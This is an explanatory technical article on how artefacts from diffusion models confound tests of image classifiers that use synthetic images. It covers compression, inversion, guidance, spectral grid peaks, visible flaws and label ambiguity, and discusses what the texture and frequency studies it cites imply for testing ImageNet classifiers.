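# Generation artefacts as a confound in classifier failures found with synthetic test images

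## How can a synthetic test image mislead about why a classifier failed?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "pizza". Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the returned class matches the label. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1k, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that dates from 2012. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* dataset card lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers typically report accuracy on the validation images because the labels of the separate test set are not public.

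A classifier's accuracy on a test collection holds for pictures like those in the collection. A tester who wants to use the classifier on snowy roads needs pictures of snowy roads, and there may be too few photographs of a rare combination of object and setting. Testers therefore increasingly use generative models to produce the pictures. The change that the tester wants to probe, such as snow, a new background or a smaller object, is called the shift. If accuracy falls, the tester would like to conclude that the classifier has a semantic weakness, meaning that it tends to fail when a scene's content changes in that way, in real photographs as well as synthetic ones. That conclusion is safe only if nothing else important changed along with the shift. A confound is a second difference between the two sets of test images that could explain the fall, and image generators introduce several.

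### How diffusion models make test images

Most synthetic test images now come from diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to an image in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in each noisy version. To generate an image, the program starts from pure random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time, until a new image remains.

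Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this take much less computation by working on compressed images instead of pixels. They first train an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising then happens on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end. They argued that most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people can barely perceive, so a model that works on pixels uses much of its computation on that detail. The compression loses some of that detail, and the decoder produces the fine grain of every finished picture, whatever the picture shows.

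Another network converts a text prompt, such as "a photo of a dog on a beach", into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network combine these vectors with the latent at each step, so that the noise prediction depends on the words. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that the engineers added. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model used in many of the experiments on this subject, has this structure. Its guidance scale setting controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that a high value reduces variety and sometimes quality.

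A tester can generate a whole image from a prompt or edit a real photograph. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) takes its labels and subject area from existing datasets and generates all 700 test images. Generating whole images gives the tester great freedom, but the tester describes the scene in only a few words and the model fills in the rest, including the camera angle, the breed of the dog and the other objects on the table.

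Editing keeps more of the original scene. The program may repaint one region of a photograph and leave the other pixels alone, as *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) does. Or it may use inversion to find the noise or latent code from which the model will reproduce the photograph, then denoise again with an altered prompt. Automatic realism scores do not reliably show whether editing or full generation stays closer to photography. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, the repainted photographs scored slightly below the real ones, while images generated entirely by Stable Diffusion scored above the real photographs on some of the same measures.

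### Plates in the grass

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran into an ordinary confound when they tested how well a ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, recognises plates lying in grass. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier was right on 2% of the resulting images. At face value, this suggests that a grass background is enough to stop the classifier from recognising a plate.

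The same group had a second way of making the pictures. They use the term "dataset interface" for any method that takes an existing dataset and a requested shift and returns images that look as if they came from that dataset except for the shift. A good interface should show the shift, keep the object as it appears in the dataset, and work fast enough for tests over many classes. Taking new photographs by hand meets the first two requirements but is very expensive. Searching the web is quick, but often no picture exists with both the object and the setting. Prompting a generator with the class name is quick and flexible, but the model's typical "dog" may be a different breed from the dogs in the dataset.

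Their remedy was Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a text-to-image model a new word. For each ImageNet class, they froze the diffusion model and optimised a single new vector in its text space over 3,000 steps, so that prompts containing the new word fitted that class's training images. The resulting set of 1,000 words is called ImageNet\*. The tester writes the same prompt as before but replaces "plate" with the learned word.

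With these prompts the classifier scored 90% on plates with no requested shift and 75% on plates in the grass, a drop of 15 points rather than a collapse to 2%. The discrepancy arose because ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, whereas Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, even when the prompt was simply "a photo of a plate". When Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet\* to generate empty plates, with no request for grass, accuracy fell to 6%. They then ran the classifier on real photographs of a plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and took the results as confirmation that emptiness was to blame. The paper shows the predicted class beneath each photograph but gives no accuracy figures for them, so the photographs support the diagnosis but don't measure the size of either effect.

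These results come from an early version of the technology, but the problem persists. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that gradually varies conditions such as weather, starts from the observation that Stable Diffusion's images differ from ImageNet's and significantly lower classifier accuracy. It also uses learned class words to narrow the difference.

### Four causes of a failure

The empty plates were an unintended content change by the generator, but a real photograph could also show empty plates. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, almost all the plates in the results were empty too. Those images came from the web rather than a diffusion model, so the texture of generated images cannot explain the confound.

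An artefact is any property, visible or invisible, that the generation process adds to an image and that is not part of the intended content. *LGCount* (2026), a work on training networks to count objects, gives a simple example that doesn't involve a diffusion model. Pasting two real photographs side by side leaves a visible seam, which a network can exploit as a cue even though it has nothing to do with the objects. Diffusion models leave subtler marks, in fine texture or in details that the decoder fails to restore. A mark does not necessarily affect a classifier. When *PRISM* (2025) reconstructed medical images without editing them, small lettering came out badly, but the change in the classifier's outputs was close to zero.

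A classifier can also be counted as mistaken because the image does not show what the tester believes it shows. To measure how common this can be, Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza, and varied the latents of correctly classified images until the classifier, a VGG19 network, gave a different answer. Two people then judged each failure. With small variations, both judges found a recognisable object in 79 of the teddy bear failures, but only 39 of those 79 were still teddy bears. In the other 40, the classifier may well have been right to change its answer. For pizza, 65 of 70 kept their label. With larger variations, 56% of teddy bears and 86% of pizzas kept their label. The rate of wrong labels therefore differs greatly between classes even with one generator and one procedure, so a rate measured for one class does not reliably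 predict the rate for another. Human checks remain part of current practice. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, for example, uses them to assess both the realism of its images and whether they keep their labels.

Labels also go wrong before any generator is involved. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and annotators only had to confirm that a proposed object was present. Kisel and colleagues report that, as a result, the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, contains many actual tigers, and that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for what is now the same machine. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already warned that accuracy can penalise a classifier for a correct description that differs from the official one. Ambiguous class names also cause problems in prompts.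 ImageNet has two classes named "crane", a bird and a machine, so a tester who types "a photo of a crane" for the bird class may receive a picture of the machine.

The plates are arguably a case of this. ImageNet's *browse synsets* page gives "plate" the number n07579787, which is close to hot pot (n07590611) and bagel (n07693725) and far from tray (n04476259). WordNet has several senses of "plate", and the one among the foods is a main course served on a plate. If ImageNet uses that sense, an empty plate is an out-of-class image, one that no longer shows the class it is labelled with, and the classifier's 6% reflects the meaning of its training labels more than a weakness. The failure still matters to anyone who needs a machine to recognise crockery, but the fault would lie in the choice of class, and a more robust network trained on the same labels would not fix it.

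Once the tester has excluded these three causes, the remaining one is the shift itself. The causes can act together on one image, and they call for different checks. A person can spot an empty plate or a missing teddy bear by looking, but the tester has to compare accuracies to detect an invisible artefact.

### Real and synthetic, base and shifted

The comparison needs four sets of images of the same classes: real photographs with and without the shift, and synthetic images with and without it. When the tester generates images from prompts, the synthetic images without the shift are base synthetic images, made from prompts that name only the class. When the tester edits photographs, the synthetic images without the shift are null edits, which are real images put through the whole editing pipeline with no change requested, as in the reconstructions of *PRISM*.

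A classifier has accuracy *a* on real base images, *b* on synthetic base images, *c* on synthetic shifted images and *d* on real shifted images. The tester wants to measure the real drop, *a* − *d*, but does not have *d* if they turned to a generator because they lacked shifted photographs. A tester who naively uses *a* − *c* instead is comparing ordinary test photographs with generated snow, and so attributes to the snow every effect peculiar to the generator.

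A better substitute is the drop within synthetic images, *b* − *c*. Vendrow and colleagues use it in their own benchmark of 23 shifts, where they subtract accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on base images of the same classes, both made with ImageNet\*. Whatever the generator does equally to both sets cancels out. The error that is left follows from rearranging the terms:

(*b* − *c*) − (*a* − *d*) = (*d* − *c*) − (*a* − *b*)

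The right-hand side contains two real-synthetic gaps, the first with the shift and the second without it. Each gap is accuracy on real images minus accuracy on synthetic images of the same classes and conditions. The synthetic drop therefore equals the real drop only if the two gaps are equal, though both can be large. The drops still match if the generator lowers the classifier's accuracy by 20 points under every condition, but if it lowers accuracy by 5 points on snowy images and has no effect on plain ones, the synthetic drop is 5 points larger than the real one. Statisticians call the difference between the gaps an interaction.

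An invented example, with snow as the shift, makes the arithmetic concrete. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Invented figures | Base | Snow | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Synthetic images | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| Real-synthetic gap | 4 | 6 | 2 (interaction, gap with snow minus gap without) |

The naive comparison, between 80 on real photographs without snow and 66 on synthetic images with snow, gives a drop of 14 points. The true drop is 8. The other 6 points are the 4-point gap between real and synthetic images without snow, and a 2-point interaction, which is the extra drop that snow causes in synthetic images. Comparing against base synthetic images removes the gap and gives a drop of 10, which still includes the interaction because only real snowy photographs can reveal it.

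Synthetic images can also make snow look less harmful than it is. If real snowy photographs scored 64 instead of 72, perhaps because the generator draws light snowfall while real snow hides half the object, the true drop would be 16 points, the gap under snow would be −2, and the interaction would be −6. Both substitutes would then understate the drop, so even the naive one is not a safe upper limit.

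An interaction as small as 2 points is also hard to measure. With 1,000 independent images in each of the four sets in the first example, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.8 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,700 images per set. If the synthetic images are edits of the same photographs, pairing reduces the error because much of the variation between scenes cancels.

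There is good reason to expect interactions in practice. Vendrow and colleagues filtered their images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and discarded those that seemed to lack the object or the shift. The filter kept 93% of the base images, 80% of those meant to show grass, 73% for snow, 48% for rain and 30% for a person beside the object. The rates for shifted images were lower partly because those images had to pass a second test. Even so, when a generator meets some requests much less reliably than others, its images are unlikely to differ from photographs by the same amount for every request.

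The plates are a more extreme case. When Vendrow and colleagues prompted with class names, accuracy was low whatever shift they requested, because the plates were empty. A careful tester who knew to compare against base synthetic images, but had only the class-name prompt, would have compared a very low score on the grass images with 2% on the base images. The tester would have concluded that grass makes hardly any difference, when in fact accuracy was already too near zero to fall much. The learned class words restored the food, so accuracy started high enough for the 15-point drop to appear. The paper doesn't report accuracy for real plates in real grass, so it is still unknown whether they would show the same drop.

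Errors in either direction create problems for the tester. A tester who believes the 2% figure will collect photographs of plates on lawns and retrain the classifier on them to fix a weakness that barely exists. If the new plates hold food, as ImageNet's do, the classifier may still fail on empty ones, both indoors and outdoors. Maryam and colleagues similarly complain that images outside the task take up a tester's time and give no useful information about defects in the classifier.

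The opposite mistake is to dismiss the whole result because the images are odd. In the first snow example, a tester who attributes all 14 points to the generator releases a classifier that will lose 8 points in real snow. For a photo-sorting program, that loss may be tolerable, and needless retraining would be worse. For a vehicle's camera, missing the weakness is worse, and collecting a few hundred real photographs of the suspected condition takes little effort by comparison, even if they can only detect a large drop.

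## What artefacts do diffusion models leave in images?

Editing a real photograph with a diffusion model involves more stages than generating an image from a prompt, and those stages include nearly every source of artefacts. The program encodes the photograph as a latent, inverts the latent to noise, denoises it under a new prompt and decodes the result. Some programs then paste the changed region back into the original. Generating an image from a prompt involves only denoising and decoding, but both still leave artefacts.

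### From photograph to noise

Compression causes the first loss. The original Stable Diffusion turns a photograph of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, 48 times fewer numbers than the photograph had. Each cell covers a square of 8 × 8 pixels, and four numbers can't record all the fine detail in it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 keeps 16 numbers per cell, so it loses less detail, but still some. Small lettering and distant faces suffer most because they depend on only a few pixels. *VIVAT* (2025), a paper on training autoencoders (the encoder and decoder together), illustrates five visible defects: blur, corner marks, grids, droplets and shifts in colour.

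Inversion adds a different kind of error. To run denoising backwards, the program would need the network's noise prediction for the next, noisier latent, which it has not computed yet. Common inversion methods use the prediction for the current latent instead. The two predictions differ slightly, and the error builds up over dozens of steps, so the reconstruction drifts from the photograph. Strong text guidance during reconstruction makes the drift worse if the program used none during inversion. These errors vary between photographs, so a tester should run the null edit on the same photographs as the real edit.

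### Denoising and guidance

Photographs hold most of their contrast in broad shapes and little in fine texture, whereas the noise used in training is equally strong at every scale, so a little noise hides a bear's fur but it takes far more to hide its outline. Denoising reverses this order, so outlines form early and texture forms late. *DIAMOND* (2026), a method for suppressing artefacts during generation, shows this order in both SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, and the newer FLUX.2 [dev]. The training objective can also make texture too smooth, because when many arrangements of fur are equally plausible, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average. Later steps let the model produce one arrangement, but some of the smoothness can remain.

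Running more denoising steps does not remove every artefact. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) compares images generated from the same starting noise using between 50 and 1,000 steps. Well-formed regions changed slightly in their details, while malformed regions barely changed. The paper therefore attributes the malformed regions to the network's predictions rather than to steps that are too coarse.

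The prompt has its own effect. At each step, many text-to-image programs predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = *n* + *w* × (*p* − *n*)

Here *p* is the prediction with the prompt, *n* is the prediction without it, and *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1 the program uses *p* unchanged. Stable Diffusion users commonly set *w* to around 7.5, which pushes the latent well beyond what the network predicted with or without the prompt. High settings tend to produce saturated colours, hard contrast and stereotyped compositions. The direction of the push also depends on the prompt, so "a dog in the snow" moves the latent differently from "a dog". Keeping the guidance scale fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that base and shifted images have equal artefacts.

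### Decoding and blending

To turn 64 × 64 cells into 512 × 512 pixels, the decoder doubles the width and height of the grid three times. Each doubling creates new positions, which the network fills with copies of neighbouring values or with zeros. A convolution, a small filter that slides across the grid, then blends them with the old values. If the filter treats old and new positions even slightly differently, the unevenness repeats every two positions. After three doublings, the final image can carry marks that repeat every 2, 4 or 8 pixels. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, Durall and colleagues traced spectral distortions in an older family of generators to this kind of upsampling and found that both common upsampling methods can cause the distortions.

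If a program repaints one region of a photo and keeps the whole decoded picture, the area that was meant to stay untouched has also gone through the autoencoder. If it instead pastes the original pixels back outside the region, the picture has camera grain on one side of the boundary and decoder texture on the other. A soft mask hides the boundary from the eye by mixing the two textures over a few pixels, but the difference across it remains. When the original pixels are pasted back, the position of the artefacts depends on the test. A background swap puts them around the object, while a test of the object's colour puts them on the object itself.

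### Finding the marks in a spectrum

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Low frequencies are widely spaced stripes that make up broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies are closely spaced stripes that make up edges, hair and grain. Frequency is measured in cycles per pixel, and the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, at 0.5 cycles per pixel, alternates between light and dark at every pixel. A power spectrum plots the squared strength of every pattern. In photographs, each doubling of frequency cuts power to roughly a quarter. A faint mark that repeats every 8 pixels adds power at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel, which appear in the plot as a lattice of bright dots.

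In a single picture, the scene usually hides these dots. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) removed most of the scene by running a denoising filter on each image and subtracting the result from the original. They then averaged the power spectra of the remaining noise residuals, using 1,000 from each source. Leftover edges and grain differ from image to image and average out to a smooth background, while a mark tied to the pixel grid appears in the same place in every spectrum.

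In images from three closely related latent diffusion models, the method found spectral peaks at frequencies that matched how much the decoder enlarges the latent. Two of the models enlarge it by a factor of 4, and their spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. The third enlarges it by a factor of 8 and had peaks at multiples of 1/8. All three were trained on different photographs, yet the two models with a factor of 4 had the same peaks, so the enlargement explains the peaks better than the training photographs do.

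Corvi and colleagues also averaged each spectrum around rings of equal frequency and compared each generator's images only with the photographs it was trained on. Most of the photographs followed the expected power law almost exactly. The generated images departed from it in one or more frequency ranges, usually with too little energy at intermediate frequencies, and the generators reproduced diagonal detail especially poorly. These differences are in ordinary texture, so a filter that removes spectral peaks would leave them in place.

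Some regular marks come from the file format. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves peaks in the frequency spectrum at multiples of 1/8. Corvi and colleagues found that two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75 had learned to reproduce the compression grid. The same types of model trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible, did not reproduce it. Strong compression after generation completely hid the generator's own pattern. ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, so comparing them with uncompressed synthetic images changes the file format as well as the origin of the images.

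Resizing also affects which artefacts reach the classifier. Many ImageNet classifiers take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. If the tester shrinks a 1,024-pixel image to that size, marks 8 pixels apart end up 1.75 pixels apart. That spacing is too fine for the pixel grid to represent, and a smoothing resize removes most of these marks. Marks 16 pixels apart end up 3.5 pixels apart and can survive.

### How the marks changed with newer generators

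Before diffusion models, most image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces an image in a single pass and another tries to tell it from a real one. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) gives average spectra for two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN, trained on celebrity faces. Each spectrum had its own pattern and generally differed more from that of real photographs at higher frequencies. Latent diffusion models also show the upsampling peaks found in GANs, because their decoders enlarge a small grid in much the same way. Newer generators are not cleaner in every respect. Among those Corvi and colleagues examined, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 came closest to the spectrum of their real photographs, although interpolation had already softened those photographs and made them easier to match.

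Many recent generators denoise with a transformer, which splits the latent into small patches and processes each as one unit, called a token. Several also use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of a straight path between noise and latent. These generators still use a decoder, and the peaks persist. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) reports them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. It also reports fainter peaks in real photographs passed through an autoencoder without any diffusion step. A null edit therefore contains decoder artefacts even if inversion is perfect.

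To measure how strong the peaks are, Mandelli and colleagues built a detector with no learned parts. It averages an image's energy at the frequencies of a 16-pixel grid and labels the image synthetic if the average exceeds a threshold, which gave false alarms on 5% of a separate set of photographs. It detected every Flux 1.1 Pro image and 97% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 33% of SDXL's. They then erased the peaks of an 8-pixel grid. The detector caught as many Flux 1.1 Pro images as before and 15% fewer from Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they erased the whole 16-pixel grid, detections fell by 75% for Flux 1.1 Pro and 100% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both generators leave a 16-pixel pattern that the older factors of 4 and 8 do not explain.

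The transformer's patches are a plausible source. *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (2026) cites an earlier observation that the period in pixels equals the patch size multiplied by the autoencoder's scale factor. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has patches of 2 × 2 cells and a scale factor of 8, which gives a period of 16 pixels. The formula gives only a possible period. Flux.1 has the same patch size and scale factor, yet erasing only the 8-pixel peaks removed 97% of the simple detector's successes on its images.

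In *OP4KSR*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain how such a grid can arise in a Flux-based model that enlarges photographs in a single step. The grid repeated every 32 pixels, exactly the width of one token, because the autoencoder has a scale factor of 16 and each token holds a patch of 2 × 2 cells. They attribute the grid to two features of the transformer. First, the model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of its numbers, but with the usual setting only 8 of the 28 rotations differ by more than 5 degrees between neighbouring tokens, so neighbours are hard to tell apart. Second, the four cells in a token share a single position, and the model later unpacks them in a fixed order. In smooth areas, neighbouring tokens therefore receive nearly the same values, and the unpacked pattern repeats. The latents were smooth before the transformer and showed the grid after it, which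 rules out the decoder as the origin.

The grid appeared mainly on water, lawns, walls and faces, since busy textures vary enough to break up the repetition. Snow is also smooth, so a test that shifts the weather to snow could strengthen the grid too. If the grid affected the classifier, its effect would interact with the shift, and base synthetic images could not correct for that. An ordinary generator should show a much fainter grid than this single-step model, because its later steps correct many such errors.

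### What people can see

Peaks and missing texture are usually invisible. Other artefacts are plain once someone points them out, though not always before. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted the visible ones in pictures of people into five categories:

- Anatomical implausibilities, such as extra fingers, merged bodies or an overlong neck.
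- Stylistic artefacts, such as waxy skin, a cinematic gloss or parts of the picture that differ in sharpness.
- Functional implausibilities, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that melts into a jacket, or garbled text.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions or a reflection that doesn't match.
- Sociocultural implausibilities, such as swimwear at a funeral.

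The last category, unintended content changes, differs from the others because an image can have one without any visual flaw. An example is swimwear at a funeral when the prompt did not ask for it.

The group drew up the categories from earlier research and online discussions, then revised them while running a public web experiment in 2024. Visitors saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. In total, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers about 1,083 images. The main phase produced 539,749 of those answers and used 149 real photographs and 450 generated images (207 from Midjourney, 133 from Adobe Firefly and 110 from Stable Diffusion). The researchers had picked the 450 from more than 3,000 attempts because the images did not look generated at first glance.

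Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages leave out 68 generated and 4 real images that more than 90% of answers had got right, so people would score somewhat higher on the full set. Accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. Average accuracy on generated images rose from about 72% with one second of viewing to about 82% with 20 seconds.

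| Type of picture | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| Full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that generated images of complex scenes are easier to identify, because there are more places where a mistake can appear. The averages only partly support this, since candid groups are the most complex type but were almost as hard to judge as portraits.

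For someone building a test set, the hand-picking matters more than the headline accuracy of 76%. The group took 39 of the prompts, generated at least 11 new images from each and kept them all. The hand-picked images fooled people more often than 84% of the new ones did. A tester who generates thousands of images and looks at few of them should therefore expect more visible faults than in the hand-picked images.

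People also tend to look for anatomical faults more than functional ones. When the researchers annotated the 218 generated images that people found hardest, 59% had functional implausibilities, 51% had anatomical ones and 39% had stylistic artefacts. Yet 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional faults. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, sorted the comments, so the comment percentages are approximate. ImageNet consists largely of objects and animals, where a racket with slack strings is a more relevant fault than a sixth finger, and reviewers who mainly check hands and faces will miss faults like the slack strings.

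*SynArtifact* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how common visible faults were in an older collection without such careful selection. Its 1,310 images came mostly from Stable Diffusion versions up to 2.1, and annotators found artefacts in 768 of them (59%). Distorted shapes were the most common, and lighting errors were rare. Later generators still made many of the same mistakes. *DiffDoctor* (2025), which retrains generators to avoid visible artefacts, shows FLUX.1 producing distorted words, extra limbs and malformed hands. Retraining made these faults less frequent and left the layout of the pictures much the same.

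### Telling originals from copies

A machine can recognise a generated image that has no visible faults. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, recreated eight complete ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs in each. A vision-language model captioned all 10,400 photographs, and FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set using the captions as prompts. HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 images because it was so expensive to run, bringing the total to 32,200.

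The researchers then trained a network to separate photographs from copies, using V-JEPA, a vision model that had not been pretrained on ImageNet. They measured accuracy within each animal class before averaging, so that differences in the mix of animals could not inflate the result. The paper plots accuracy for each generator without giving percentages in the text, but describes the separation as almost perfect for all four. The researchers advise caution in comparing HunyuanImage with the other three because its sample was smaller.

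Copies from all four generators therefore differ measurably from photographs in at least one way, but it is less certain how. The copies may vary less in pose, framing or background, because a caption leaves out much of a photograph. They may also differ in compression history, because Odunlami and colleagues describe no step to match it to that of ImageNet's JPEGs. Either difference would let a network separate the two sets without detecting anything that the denoiser or decoder did.

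Even a difference that comes from the generator does not necessarily affect another classifier. Odunlami and colleagues showed that it can in principle, by training a network with correct labels on synthetic images and reversed labels on real ones. The network misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images and up to 99.25% of the real ones. They add that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. When they trained 90 networks of 14 types normally, on synthetic images alone, those that made more errors on synthetic images also tended to make more on real ones. The squared correlation reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image. This is encouraging for synthetic testing, but testers usually examine classifiers trained on photographs, so the result does not apply directly.

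Networks trained to detect generated images don't use every artefact available to them. Mandelli and colleagues erased the spectral peaks and reran five detectors that had worked well before. One lost about half of its detections on average. The other four lost at most 26%, and one of them lost almost nothing, although the peaks had been strong enough for a fixed formula to find. An ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't trained to separate real from synthetic images, so an experimenter has to change an artefact while leaving the scene alone to learn whether the classifier responds to it.

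## Do ordinary classifiers respond to these artefacts?

An artefact can confound a test only if it affects the classifier's output. If it affects the output equally on base and shifted synthetic images, the effect cancels out of the drop in performance between them. A tester therefore also needs to know whether the effect is larger on shifted images, but most published evidence covers only whether there is an effect.

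A classifier trained only on photographs may still respond to generation artefacts, because it may have learned to use fine texture and high frequencies, which generators reproduce least well.

### How much classifiers depend on texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify an image by shape or texture when the two conflict. CNNs (convolutional neural networks), such as ResNet-50, are built from small sliding filters. The group took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They used a style-transfer program to repaint the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. People and networks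 each had to pick one category per image.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 22% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17% to 43%. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, a variant of ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so cannot relate a dog's ear to its tail. Its five highest-scoring classes still included the correct one for 70% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 93% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised the rate at which it chose the shape to 81%.

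Later work has considerably weakened the evidence that CNNs are biased towards texture, and so the case for treating badly rendered fur as a serious threat to any test of them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills far more of the picture. They also argue that a network's choice between conflicting cues does not show which cue it needs in an ordinary photograph. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but largely preserves edges, and broke up local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

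| Share of original accuracy retained | Texture smoothed | Local shape broken up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95% | 76% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (newer CNN) | 93% | 65% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 92% | 64% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |

On these figures, the older ResNet-50 relies much more on local shape than on texture, and newer architectures and training methods reduce reliance on both. A malformed part, such as a strap that merges into a jacket, may therefore do more harm than missing grain. The texture column probably understates the losses on ordinary test images, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. They also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than those trained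 on everyday photographs, so missing grain is a greater concern when testing land-cover classifiers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a different fault in the 2018 images. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all 1,000 classes instead of 16 categories, the networks recognised the shape in only 4% of the repainted images and the texture in 21%. A preference computed from so few correct answers is weak evidence of how a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues then built a new collection of separate shape and texture images that people could recognise reliably. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, both preferred shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization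 in Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that randomising textures did not impair several recent transformers at separating an object from its background.

Classifiers that prefer shape can still respond to texture. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both cues, including among OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models. Even CLIP lost 5% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed. That loss may be small for a theory of vision, but it is as large as many of the drops that testers attribute to a shift.

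### Sensitivity to frequency

The first experiments on frequency, in the late 2010s, used small networks and small images. Of these, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo, 2017) most closely resembles testing on synthetic images. The study filtered two collections of small pictures to change their Fourier statistics while keeping the objects recognisable, then trained and tested networks on different versions. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between test sets with the same content, and making the networks much deeper hardly helped.

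Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. People can barely make out the high-frequency parts of the eight images they show, while the low-frequency parts look almost like the originals. Yet a ResNet-18 classified all eight correctly from the high-frequency part alone and wrongly from the low-frequency part. The group picked these images as illustrations, so they don't indicate how common such cases are. In a broader test, a network trained only on low-frequency parts reached 75% accuracy on unfiltered images, while one trained on high-frequency parts stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, which suggests that low frequencies matter more.

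Networks can nevertheless recognise many images from high frequencies alone. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on images stripped of nearly everything except fine detail, and accuracy exceeded 50%. With only the broadest blobs of colour left, it exceeded 30%. They then tested a ResNet-50 trained on normal images by adding one striped pattern of fixed strength to every validation image, recording the error rate, and repeating this for many spacings and directions. The network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns pushed its error above 90%.

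A generator's spectral peaks are also striped patterns, so the map indicates which frequencies could do harm, but it doesn't show whether a peak of realistic strength changes any answers. On a 224 × 224 image, the stripes that Yin and colleagues added varied by about 7% of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, whereas the peaks from a decoder are usually invisible. Sensitivity also depends on training, since networks trained on images with added random noise became much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.

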